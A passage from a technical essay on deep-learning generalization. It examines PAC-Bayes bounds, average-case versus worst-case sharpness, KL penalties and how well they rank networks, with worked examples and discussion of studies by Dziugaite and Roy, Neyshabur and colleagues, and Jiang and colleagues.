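3. The trained network does about as well on new data as its disturbed copies.
4. For real networks the bound is low enough to be informative.
5. Networks generalize because the terms in the bound are small.

Steps 1 and 2 are theorems. Steps 3 to 5 are claims about real networks, and all of them are open to objections.

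### Prior, posterior and KL divergence

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over weights. We fix the prior $P$ before seeing the training data. It might be a normal distribution centred on zero. The posterior $Q$ may depend on the data, and here it is the distribution of $w + \delta$, the trained weights plus random noise. (Despite its name, it need not come from Bayes' rule.) The KL divergence measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$:

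$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(v)}{P(v)}\right].$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on weights that are unlikely under $P$.

Write $L_{\text{new}}$ for the expected loss on new data and $m$ for the number of training examples (not the group size in m-sharpness). The loss must lie between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. Then, with probability at least $1-\eta$ over the draw of the training set,

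$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{new}}(w+\delta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] + 4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2m/\eta)}{m}}.$$

This holds for every posterior at once, so we can choose $Q$ after looking at the data.

The proof starts with a network drawn from the prior. Since the prior does not depend on the training set, the network's training loss is an ordinary sample average, and it is very unlikely to be far from the loss on new data. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan then extends this result from the prior to the posterior. For any function $X$ of the weights,

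$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^X\big].$$

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, describe this change of distribution as the step such proofs depend on. Setting $X$ to a multiple of $L_{\text{new}} - L$ bounds the expected gap under $Q$. This expectation is an average over the noise, and the proof takes no maximum over disturbances, so average-case sharpness enters the bound without anyone choosing it as the measure of width.

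### The Gaussian form and a worked example

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, give the KL divergence between two normal distributions over $d$ weights, with means $\mu_Q, \mu_P$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_Q, \Sigma_P$:

$$\tfrac12\left(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q) - d + (\mu_Q-\mu_P)^\top\Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_Q-\mu_P) + \ln\frac{\det\Sigma_P}{\det\Sigma_Q}\right).$$

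Centre the prior on zero, and let both distributions have variance $s^2$ in every weight. The trace is then $d$, which cancels the $-d$, and the logarithm is zero because the determinants are equal. All that remains is $\|w\|^2/2s^2$. The expected training loss is $L(w) + S_{\text{avg}}(w;s)$ by the definition of average-case sharpness, so the bound becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{new}}(w+\delta)\big] \le L(w) + S_{\text{avg}}(w;s) + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{2s^2} + \ln\frac{2m}{\eta}\right)}.$$

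Take a network with squared norm 500 and 50,000 training examples, and let $\eta$ be 0.05. The log term is then 14.5, and the last term of the bound (the norm term) depends on the noise as follows:

| Noise $s$ | $\lVert w\rVert^2/2s^2$ | Norm term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,500,000 | 28.3 |
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 2.8 |
| 0.28 | 3,189 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.3 |

A limit of 2.8 on an error rate is useless, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The norm term falls below 1 only when the noise exceeds about 0.28, and noise that large would ruin most networks. If the squared norm of 500 is spread over 1.65 million weights, as many as in the random-label experiment, a typical weight has size 0.017, a sixteenth of that noise. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell to 67%.

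So the noise level sets up a trade-off: more noise reduces the norm term but increases sharpness. For small noise, sharpness is about $\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$. If we ignore the log term, the norm term is $4\|w\|/(s\sqrt{2m})$. The sum of the two is smallest when $s^3 = 4\|w\|/(\sqrt{2m}\,\mathrm{tr}(H))$, where it equals

$$3\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

This is only a rough guide, because it treats the loss as quadratic at noise levels where it may not be. Choosing $s$ after seeing the data also loosens the bound slightly. But it shows that the trace and the squared norm enter as a product, so halving one helps as much as halving the other. In the example, the sum is below 1 only if the trace is below 3.7. Two networks with the same average-case sharpness get different bounds if their norms differ, so the bound does not support the claim that average width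 alone governs generalization.

Some kinds of rescaling also leave the product unchanged. If every weight feeds into a normalization step, making all the weights ten times larger multiplies the squared norm by 100 and divides the trace by 100. But scaling one ReLU layer up and the next down by the same factor can still change the product. In the two-weight network from the rescaling objection, the squared norm and the trace are both 2 at $(1, 1)$ and both 100.01 at $(10,\ 0.1)$, so the product rises from 4 to about 10,000 while the outputs stay the same.

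The requirement that the loss lie between 0 and 1 also affects which loss's "sharpness" is measured, because it rules out cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. The error rate meets the requirement, but it changes in jumps as the weights change, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The formula with the trace therefore applies only to a smooth, bounded substitute for either.

### The cost of using the worst case

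Worst-case sharpness can enter a PAC-Bayes bound only as an upper limit on average sharpness. If nearly all the noise falls inside a ball of radius $r$, the average rise in loss is at most about the largest rise in that ball. Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a bound of this kind.

The ball has to be very large, because the noise has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$, which grows with the square root of the number of weights. With 1.65 million weights and $s = 0.1$, the radius is about 128. The weight vector in the example has a length of only 22, so the ball contains the point where every weight is zero. At that point the network gives the same output for every image, so it gets 90% of them wrong in a balanced ten-class problem.

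Less noise would shrink the ball but increase the norm term. The ball excludes the all-zero network only if $s\sqrt{d} < \|w\|$, which makes $\|w\|^2/2s^2$ larger than $d/2$ and the norm term larger than $4\sqrt{d/2m}$. That is below 1 only if the network has fewer than $m/8$ weights, or 6,250 weights for 50,000 examples. (The tighter inequality given below raises the limit to 200,000, still far fewer than 1.65 million.) Centring the prior on the random initial weights does not help, because the ball then contains the untrained network instead.

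The average-case bound avoids this problem because random noise is very unlikely to point from the trained weights straight to zero. This is a good reason to prefer the average when proving guarantees. Worst-case sharpness may still be just as good at predicting which of two networks generalizes better, because a measure can rank networks correctly even if it gives useless bounds.

### From the disturbed network to the trained one

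The bound applies to copies of the trained network with noise added to their weights, but people use the network without noise. If the loss on new data were higher at the trained weights than around them, the bound could be correct while the trained network did badly.

In practice, adding noise to a network's weights usually increases its error. Dziugaite and Roy's trained networks had test error rates between 1.3% and 1.8%, while the noisy versions had rates between 3.2% and 3.5%. They also adjusted the centre of the noise slightly, but the original weights stayed well inside the noise distribution. Because the trained networks had lower error, a bound on the noisy networks' error also covers them, although no theorem guarantees this in general. Dziugaite and Roy wrote that going from the noisy network back to the noiseless one may require additional structure.

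*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) uses a measurement in place of the missing theorem. It takes a second model, the surrogate, that has a good bound, and estimates how often the surrogate and the trained network disagree on unlabelled examples that neither has seen. The trained network's error is at most the surrogate's error plus this disagreement rate. The surrogate can be a disturbed network with a PAC-Bayes bound, or a compressed model with another kind of guarantee. If it is the disturbed network, the disagreement rate is a kind of average-case sharpness, measured on new inputs instead of the training set. The method answers the objection without changing the trained network, but it needs some extra unlabelled data.

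Noise may also damage a network mainly in its last layer. Göring and colleagues classified images by the labels of their nearest neighbours, which they found by comparing the features that enter the last layer. At the noise level that reduced the ResNet-18's own accuracy to 67%, this method was still 84% accurate. The difference ranged from 2 to 46 percentage points across activation functions and rates of wrong training labels. In such networks, average-case sharpness partly measures how easily noise disrupts the last layer, even when the features that enter it remain useful.

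### Which bounds are low enough to be informative

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than the trivial limit. According to Bazinet and colleagues, most bounds are vacuous for medium-to-large networks or apply only to a modified version of the network.

Much of the failure in the worked example comes from the factor of 4. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from a sharper inequality and list several simpler forms of it, including

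$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{new}}(w+\delta)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[L(w+\delta)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\eta)}{2m}}.$$

With noise of 0.1, the last term falls from 2.8 to 0.50. If the disturbed network made no errors on the training set, the sharper inequality would limit the error on new data to 39%. The sum still includes the product of squared norm and trace, but the trace in the example can now be as high as 118 before the sum reaches 1. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledged that their form of the bound was not tight. They chose to plot sharpness against KL rather than optimize the balance between the bound's terms.

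Dziugaite and Roy did optimize it. They sorted the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained networks on 55,000 images with SGD. They then started from each trained network and adjusted the weights, a separate noise variance for every weight, and the variance of the prior to minimize the bound. They also centred the prior on the random initial weights, so the bound depends on the weights' squared distance from where training began instead of their squared norm. In a network with 471,000 weights, the initial weights alone have a squared norm of roughly 600, all of which would count toward the bound if the prior were centred on zero.

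| Hidden layers | Weights | Labels | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | True | 2.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| Two of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | True | 2.9% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| One of 600 units | 472,000 | Random | 11.2% | 50.3% | 201,131 | Vacuous |

All six networks trained on true labels had bounds between 16% and 22%. With the same noise and KL, the looser inequality with the factor of 4 would have given the first network in the table a penalty of 1.2, making its bound vacuous. A bound computed from held-out images was much tighter, at around 3%. Dziugaite and Roy concluded that they could demonstrate nontrivial generalization but not fully explain its magnitude.

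Bounds of this type have improved slowly. García-Pérez and colleagues trained networks directly on their bounds, with priors that did not depend on the data, and reached error bounds of 31.5% on MNIST with all ten classes and 73.8% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90% error. The CIFAR-10 result came from a four-layer network with 9,946 weights, and another four-layer network with 315,722 weights reached 75.8%. Networks with nine or more layers give vacuous bounds unless the prior depends on the data. Optimizing the bound also reduced accuracy. In one MNIST run with a bound of 33.5%, the disturbed network got 16.3% of the test digits wrong and the undisturbed one got 9.6% wrong. An ordinary fully connected network in Göring and colleagues' comparison got 1.5% wrong. The disturbed network's generalization gap was close to zero, but only because it also fitted the training data badly, with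 a training error of 17.4%.

García-Pérez and colleagues consider it very unlikely that PAC-Bayes in its current form can explain why deep learning works. They blame the KL term, which they describe as a penalty that grows with the number of weights. But when Dziugaite and Roy doubled the width of their one-layer network, increasing its weights from 471,000 to 943,000, the KL rose by only 16%.

Much tighter bounds exist. In Göring and colleagues' comparison, the best PAC-Bayes result on MNIST is a 2021 bound by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues of 2.3%, for a disturbed network whose test error was 1.4%. It relies on a prior trained on part of the data. García-Pérez and colleagues object that on CIFAR-10 the posterior hardly moves from the prior, so this approach amounts to training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. The width of the minimum then contributes little to the bound.

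The tightest recent bounds on CIFAR-10 use neither sharpness nor the norm. Using a surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the error of a ResNet-18 at 17.4%, when its test error was 5.8%. Göring and colleagues bounded the error of a ResNet-50 at 12.4%, when its test error was 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, their bound was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. They trained five extra networks, each on four fifths of the data, and added three measurements on examples those networks had not seen: the error of the nearest-neighbour method, its disagreement with the extra network, and the extra network's disagreement with the original. On CIFAR-10 these were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and statistical margins make up the rest of the bound.

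So step 4 holds for small networks on easy data, if one optimizes the noise. For larger networks, the informative bounds are tight because they use held-out data. That doesn't count against average width as an explanation, because a held-out test gives a tight bound whatever the reason the network generalizes.

### The choice of noise

The bound holds for noise of any shape, which improves the guarantee but means that average-case sharpness has no single value. In the previous section's minimum A, which has one curvature of 100 and 999 of 0.01, noise of 0.1 in every direction raised the loss by 0.55 on average. Reducing the noise to 0.01 in the steep direction alone lowers the average rise to 0.055 and adds 1.8 to the KL, which is negligible next to 50,000 examples. At minimum B all 1,000 curvatures are 1, so cutting the average rise from 5 to 0.5 means reducing the noise in every direction,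 which adds about 700 to the KL. A is nine times flatter than B when both have equal noise, and reducing the noise in A's steep direction raises that ratio to 91.

When the noise follows the curvature in this way, a few steep directions matter much less than they do in the trace. Dziugaite and Roy's optimized noise follows the curvature as closely as a separate variance for each weight allows. Their bounds are therefore tighter when there is a large region of low loss whose shape suits the network, and the expected rise in loss under equal noise can be a poor measure of that region.

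Noise in proportion to each weight would give adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not change. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest noise close to this, with standard deviation $\alpha|w_i| + \beta$, and replace the norm in the KL with $\sum_i w_i^2/(2\sigma_i^2)$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the noise in weight $i$. If $\beta$ is zero, each weight contributes $1/(2\alpha^2)$, so the sum depends on the number of weights rather than their norm. That formula also assumes a prior with the same variances as the noise, which isn't valid because those variances depend on the trained weights. If all the weights have the same size, the best valid prior with the same variance for every weight gives a KL of $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln(1 + 1/\alpha^2)$. With 1.65 million weights and noise at 10% of each weight, this is about 3.8 million, or 76 per training example, so the bound is vacuous however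 flat the minimum is. Adaptive average-case sharpness may still predict generalization well, but this simple bound gives no reason to expect it.

Rouchouse and colleagues instead handle rescaling by using whichever rescaled version of the network has the lowest KL. Rescaled networks compute the same function, so a bound for any one of them holds for all. Their algorithm provably reaches the best rescaling of the prior and the posterior. In tests on fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it typically cut the KL to about a quarter and the bound to about half, which made some vacuous bounds informative. In the two-weight example, the bound for $(1, 1)$ can be used even if training ended at $(10,\ 0.1)$. Rescaling then no longer undermines the guarantee, but the result describes a whole family of equivalent networks, and sharpness measured at the trained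 weights may be very different.

### Upper bounds and causes

The bound proves that low sharpness and a low norm together are enough to keep a disturbed network's gap small, but not that a small gap requires either, or that making a network flatter would improve it. The bounds are also loose enough to leave many other explanations possible. For example, a disturbed network with an error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1% could become much sharper, and its bound much higher, without any change in its test error.

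Dziugaite and Roy's results show that a valid bound may reveal little about how networks rank by test error. Among the six networks trained on true labels, those with higher bounds tended to have lower test error before the noise was added. The network with the lowest bound, 16.1%, had a test error of 1.8%, and the one with the highest, 22.3%, had 1.5%. These differences are small and the networks vary in size, so this is weak evidence against sharpness as a predictor. The comparison with random labels is more favourable, because the same architecture needed a KL 39 times larger to fit them, and even then its noisy version got 11% of the training labels wrong. The terms of the bound therefore distinguish a network that has memorized from one that has learned, although they do not show which term is responsible.

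An experiment that changes the suspected cause directly would be better evidence. Göring and colleagues ran one for the quantity they proposed, the nearest-neighbour error. They trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers with a penalty that pushed apart the internal signals for images of the same class. Training accuracy stayed near 100%, while test accuracy fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. The penalty may also have changed the sharpness and the norm, so the experiment does not rule them out as causes. But it does test a causal claim, which cannot be done by proving an inequality. A comparable test of average width would have to change the width during training while holding the norm steady.

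### A bound for small transformers

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) uses average-case sharpness to predict which functions a small transformer will generalize on. Each function takes a string of $T$ bits and returns a weighted sum of $\omega$ parities. Each parity depends on whether $D$ chosen bits contain an even number of ones.

They first design by hand a transformer that computes such a function exactly, and prove that the transformer's Hessian trace grows no faster than $\omega D^3$ and its squared norm no faster than $D^3 + (\log T)^2\,\omega D$. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the training data perfectly, with a norm and an expected Hessian trace under noise no greater than those of the designed one. This lets them put the designed network's values into a PAC-Bayes bound, which then depends on $\omega$ and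 $D$ and requires no measurement of the trained weights. The bound is worse for functions with more parities or more bits in each parity.

Training with penalties on the norm and the trace does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because a network could lower one by raising the other. Lintilhac and Shaikh acknowledge this and check the assumption empirically. In their trained networks, both quantities were about a hundred times lower than in the designed network. They also argue that the joint measure is more robust to rescaling, because a rescaling that reduces the sharpness often increases the norm. In the two-weight example, however, the sharpness and the norm rise together.

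The numerical results depend heavily on one term, which corrects for the change in the Hessian as the noise moves the weights. For ten parities of two bits each in strings of 20 bits, estimating this term by experiment on the designed network gives a bound that is informative with 8,192 training examples but only partly proven. Using the proven limit for the term makes the bound fully proven, but it then needs about 2 billion examples to be informative, nearly 2,000 times the 1,048,576 possible strings.

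The predicted pattern appeared in trained networks. Lintilhac and Shaikh trained on 11 random functions for each combination of $\omega$ and $D$. The average generalization gap grew faster than linearly with $D$, and more steeply when $\omega$ was larger. But functions with a high $D$ or $\omega$ are harder in many ways, so a theory based on something other than sharpness could predict the same pattern. The experiment did not vary sharpness while keeping the function fixed.

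They also apply the bound to the parity of a whole string. The bound on the error grows linearly with the string's length if the transformer computes the parity one bit at a time, writing down each intermediate result, but exponentially if it has to answer in a single step. This agrees with other researchers' observation that intermediate steps help transformers learn parity. A higher bound does not prove a higher error, though, and a better proof might lower the single-step bound.

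## What Neyshabur and colleagues claimed and measured in 2017

Neyshabur and colleagues rejected worst-case sharpness as an explanation of generalization and proposed average-case sharpness together with the norm of the weights instead. They did not claim that average width governs generalization. Their experiments give some support to the combination, but they do not show that average-case sharpness is a better explanation than worst-case sharpness, because the researchers never compared the two on equal terms.

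### The claims

According to the paper, worst-case sharpness as Keskar and colleagues defined it "does not capture the generalization behavior" of networks. One reason is that, in an experiment, some networks trained on random labels were flatter by this measure than networks trained on true labels. The other is that rescaling the weights can raise or lower the measure artificially. The rescaling argument is correct, but it applies equally to average-case sharpness, as the two-weight example showed, so only the experiment could support preferring the average to the worst case.

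The positive claim comes from the PAC-Bayes bound. Average-case sharpness controls only one of the bound's two terms, so another measure, such as a norm, must balance it. Neyshabur and colleagues find "no clear choice yet" among the measures they studied, but conclude that some combination of average-case sharpness and norms seems to capture much of how networks generalize. Neyshabur repeats the theorem, the experiments and the recommendation in his 2017 doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*.

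The 2017 view of Neyshabur and colleagues is much weaker than the claim that average width governs generalization. On their view, a network at a very wide minimum may still generalize badly if its weights are large. One conference referee called their analysis inconclusive, and another found no definite answer in it.

### How they measured sharpness and norm

For the worst case, Neyshabur and colleagues used Keskar's box at half its original width, so each weight could move by up to 0.0005 × (1 + its absolute value). They searched the box with 2,000 uphill steps of SGD. For the average case, they added Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\alpha c_i$ to each weight, where $c_i = 10|w_i| + 1$, and averaged the rise in loss over 1,000 random draws. They repeated this for a range of values of $\alpha$ and computed for each one

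$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\alpha^2 c_i^2}.$$

Large weights count for less in this sum than in the plain squared norm. When a weight grows from 0.01 to 1, its square grows 10,000-fold, but its contribution to this sum grows only 100-fold. As before, the noise depends on the trained weights, so the formula is not a valid KL divergence from a prior fixed in advance.

Plotting average-case sharpness against KL as the noise grows gives a curve for each network that shows the trade-off between the two. A lower curve is better because the network reaches the same sharpness with a smaller KL.

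For small noise we can work out what sets the height of a curve. Average-case sharpness is about $\tfrac12\alpha^2\sum_i H_{ii}c_i^2$, and multiplying it by the KL cancels $\alpha$:

$$S_{\text{avg}} \times \mathrm{KL} \approx \frac12\Big(\sum_i H_{ii}\,c_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{c_i^2}\Big).$$

The height of a network's curve depends on the product of a weighted trace and a weighted norm, so one network's curve can lie above another's because its minimum is sharper, its weights are larger, or both.

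Comparing networks at the same sharpness does not separate the effect of the norm from that of the curvature. Suppose two networks both have a squared norm of 500, but their traces are 10 and 40. If the noise $s$ is equal in every weight, the first network needs noise of 0.1 to reach an average-case sharpness of 0.05, and the second needs noise of 0.05. Their KL values, $\|w\|^2/2s^2$, are then 25,000 and 100,000, although their norms are identical. So when Neyshabur and colleagues report that some networks need a "higher norm" at a fixed sharpness, the difference may come from the curvature.

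### True labels against random labels

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a modified VGG network, an image classifier with eight convolutional layers, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. They used no weight decay and trained until the cross-entropy loss fell below 0.0001. They expected a good complexity measure to be lower for true labels, and to grow almost in proportion to the number of examples when the labels were random, because the network has to memorize each new label separately.

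Worst-case sharpness only partly met the first expectation. Networks trained on random labels were sharper than those trained on true labels in the larger cases, as expected, but less sharp in the smaller cases. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the reversal to "networks of smaller size", but they describe only one VGG architecture and varied the number of training images, so the reversal probably concerns small training sets.

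The curves of average-case sharpness against KL did better, because they were significantly lower for true labels and rose more with the number of examples when the labels were random. For example, at an average-case sharpness of 0.05, networks trained on random labels had a higher KL than those trained on true labels.

But norms alone passed the same test. The researchers computed four norms and divided each by the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They used the 5th percentile of the margin over the training images so that a few extreme images would not distort it. They divided by the margin because training with cross-entropy keeps increasing the weights even after the training error reaches zero, so the raw norm mostly reflects how long training continued. After this division, all four norms were higher for random labels,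 and the difference grew with the size of the training set. The experiment therefore does not show that average-case sharpness adds anything to the norm.

Random labels also change the data, and with it the loss surface, so a difference in sharpness between two networks may reflect their different surfaces rather than which minimum training found. Andriushchenko and colleagues exclude comparisons across different amounts of label noise for this reason, and name the 2017 paper as one that made them. The test is also easy, because the networks differ so much in generalization. A measure could detect that a network had memorized thousands of random labels and still be useless for predicting which of two ordinary networks generalizes better.

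### Minima that generalize badly by design

In the second experiment, Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks on the same 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled images, whose size they varied. Every network made no errors on the correctly labelled images, so all were global minima for that part of the data, but test error rose with the size of the confusion set.

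Norms rose with test error, but worst-case sharpness again tracked it poorly. Among networks with the same average-case sharpness, those with higher test error had a higher KL divergence.

This is better evidence than the first experiment because all the networks fit the same 10,000 images, which allows comparison on a single loss surface. But a network with a larger confusion set has to memorize more random labels, which may increase its norm and sharpness for reasons absent from ordinary training. Andriushchenko and colleagues also require all the networks in a comparison to have the same training set, which rules out this experiment too.

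The introduction to the 2017 paper describes a more relevant test. If two optimization methods train the same architecture on the same data, a good measure should be lower for the one that generalizes better. The confusion sets are a substitute for this test. A referee asked whether the measures could compare minima found by different algorithms, such as SGD with small and large batches. Keskar and colleagues had proposed worst-case sharpness to explain the difference in generalization between small and large batches, but the 2017 experiments do not include this comparison.

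### Networks of growing width

In the third experiment, the researchers varied the number of hidden units in networks with two layers of weights. They trained these networks on MNIST without batch normalization or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Thirty-two hidden units were enough to fit the training data, but larger networks had lower test error. Because nothing in the training explicitly penalized complexity, they expected a sensible measure of it to keep falling beyond 32 units, as the test error did.

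The joint measure of sharpness and KL fell up to 128 hidden units and then stopped matching the test error. The norms had trouble as well:

| Measure, divided by the margin | Beyond 128 hidden units |
|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ norm, from the squares of the weights | Rises |
| $\ell_1$-path norm, from products of weights along each path from input to output | Rises |
| $\ell_2$-path norm, from the squares of those products | Still offers some explanation, until one includes the number of hidden units as its bound requires |
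| Spectral norm, from the most that each layer can stretch its input | Rises somewhat beyond 512 units |

Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the measures they studied do not fully explain what they observed. One referee took the second and third experiments as evidence for the spectral norm and the $\ell_2$-path norm, neither of which involves sharpness. The researchers replied to the referees that even this simple change of architecture "proves challenging to study" with the suggested measures.

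A wide network can score as well on the joint measure as a narrow one. If we replace each hidden ReLU unit with two copies and divide all the weights into and out of each copy by $\sqrt2$, each copy contributes half of the original signal, so the outputs stay the same. The squared norm and the Hessian's trace also stay the same, so with small, equal noise in every weight the joint measure does not change. However, training did not find wide networks that scored as well as narrow ones.

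One possible reason is that the KL formula counts each weight's distance from zero, including its random starting value. Under common initialization schemes, a wider network starts with a larger total squared norm. Dziugaite and Roy avoided this by centring the prior on the initial weights. The 2017 experiment did not test whether that change would have fixed the joint measure.

### The theorem on average-case sharpness

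Neyshabur and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network has small average-case sharpness under three conditions. Signals must not nearly cancel as they pass through successive layers, only a small share of units may be close to switching on or off, and no unit may have incoming weights far larger than is typical for its layer. With this result, the PAC-Bayes bound grows only linearly with depth for a given number of weights, whereas many earlier bounds grow exponentially. The researchers found that the conditions held with moderate constants in a ten-layer MNIST network with about 10 million weights. But the network looked very similar before training, so the conditions cannot explain why a trained network generalizes. With the noise they suggest, the norm cancels out and the penalty in the bound becomes $\frac{\ell}{\mu^2\sigma}\sqrt{d/m}$, where $\ell$ is the number of layers, $d$ the number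 of weights, $m$ the number of examples, $\mu$ measures how well signals avoid cancelling, and $\sigma$ sets the noise level. With $\ell = 10$, $\mu = 1/4$, $\sigma = 1$ and 60,000 training images, the penalty is about 2,000, which makes the bound uninformative because the error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Why the experiments cannot separate average from worst case

The 2017 paper compares worst-case sharpness alone with average-case sharpness plus a norm. If the second does better, the improvement may come from the averaging or from the norm. To tell which, one would need results for every combination:

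| | Without a norm | With a norm |
|---|---|---|
| No sharpness | — | Tracks generalization in both VGG experiments |
| Worst-case sharpness | Unreliable in both VGG experiments | No result |
| Average-case sharpness | No result | Tracks generalization in both VGG experiments |

The results that matter most here are missing. Neyshabur and colleagues didn't test average-case sharpness without a norm, which might have failed as worst-case sharpness did, or worst-case sharpness with a norm, which might have succeeded. They could have plotted the worst-case rise in loss against the same KL, over the same range of disturbances. For small disturbances at a minimum, the height of those curves would depend on the Hessian's top eigenvalue times a norm, rather than its trace times a norm as in the average case. If the networks' spectra differed mainly in overall scale, the networks would rank in the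 same order on both sets of curves.

The two disturbances also scale differently with the size of a weight. The box's half-width roughly doubles, from about 0.0005 for a weight of 0.01 to 0.001 for a weight of 1, while the standard deviation of the random noise grows tenfold. If $\alpha$ is set so that the standard deviation equals the half-width at 0.01, it is five times the half-width at 1. The researchers also measured the worst case at only one radius but the average over a range of noise levels, so there were more chances for a difference to show up in the average.

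Cheng and colleagues describe the 2017 study as primarily qualitative and aimed at showing that sharpness needs a second factor. The experiments are better suited to that aim than to comparing two kinds of sharpness. But the need for a norm is itself uncertain, because Neyshabur and other researchers later found in a large-scale comparison that removing the norm changed the correlation little.

Cheng and colleagues paired both average-case and worst-case adaptive sharpness with the same norm, which the 2017 design did not do. They took pairs of networks in which one was lower on both sharpness and norm, and counted how often that network had the larger generalization gap. For a VGG network without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, in the zero-radius limit, this happened in 61.0% of such pairs with the trace (the average-case measure) and 59.0% with the top eigenvalue (the worst-case measure).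 With large disturbances, the rates fell to 3.0% for the average case and 5.6% for the worst case. The large disturbances were still not fully matched, because the random noise acts on every weight at full strength while the worst-case search divides a fixed total length among all the weights. But the radius mattered much more than the choice between average and worst case, so the different disturbances in the 2017 experiments could account for much of the average's apparent advantage.

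## Which measure ranks trained networks better

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the comparison that the 2017 experiments left out. They measured average-case and worst-case sharpness on the same networks, with and without a norm. Worst-case sharpness ranked the networks better in most versions, contrary to the 2017 preference for average-case sharpness. In later studies of other networks, neither measure was reliable, and the perturbation radius often mattered more than the choice between them.

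### Rank correlation

These studies mostly ask whether a measure puts networks in the same order as their generalization gaps. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, considers every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the sharper network also has the larger gap, and disagrees if it has the smaller one. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

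For example, suppose four networks have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gaps of 5, 10, 8 and 15 percentage points. Only the second and third networks are in the wrong order, so five of the six pairs agree, one disagrees, and $\tau$ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed ranking scores −1, and random guessing scores about 0. A $\tau$ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree and 30% disagree.

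A measure can get a high $\tau$ merely by reflecting one hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training, such as depth or batch size). In the collection of Jiang and colleagues, deeper networks had smaller gaps, so a measure that reflected only depth and was otherwise random would reach 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed a controlled correlation, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. They calculated $\tau$ within each such group, averaged over the groups for that hyperparameter, and then averaged over the hyperparameters. The depth-only measure drops to 0.11 on this test because it can't rank networks that differ in any other hyperparameter.

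### Seven hyperparameters and 2,187 networks

Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, stopping when the cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. Fewer than 5% failed to reach that loss. Without a common stopping point, the networks that fit the training data more closely could be identified by their loss alone. Before measuring anything, they merged batch normalization into the neighbouring weights, which removes one way for rescaling to distort the results.

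They also reversed the usual definition of sharpness, which fixes a radius and measures the rise in loss. They enlarged the disturbance until the training error reached 10%, then recorded its size. A wide minimum tolerates a large disturbance, so the inverse of this size serves as sharpness. The disturbance was Gaussian noise for the average case and the most damaging change a search could find for the worst case. One version used the same scale of disturbance for every weight, while another, called magnitude-aware in the paper, let larger weights move further, similar to adaptive sharpness.

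| Version | Worst case, overall | Worst case, controlled | Average case, overall | Average case, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same allowance, with norm | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Same allowance, without norm | 0.399 | 0.406 | 0.303 | 0.346 |
| Magnitude-aware, without norm | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.365 | 0.315 |

The worst-case measure ranks the networks better in every row. In the magnitude-aware version, it orders about 74% of all pairs correctly, against 68% for the average-case measure. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the correlations had a standard deviation below 0.01 across five repeats of the experiment. On a second data set, photographs of house numbers, the magnitude-aware measures tied on the overall correlation at 0.57, but the worst-case measure had a much higher controlled correlation, at 0.517 against 0.336. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge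 that the worst-case measure nevertheless gives the looser PAC-Bayes bound.

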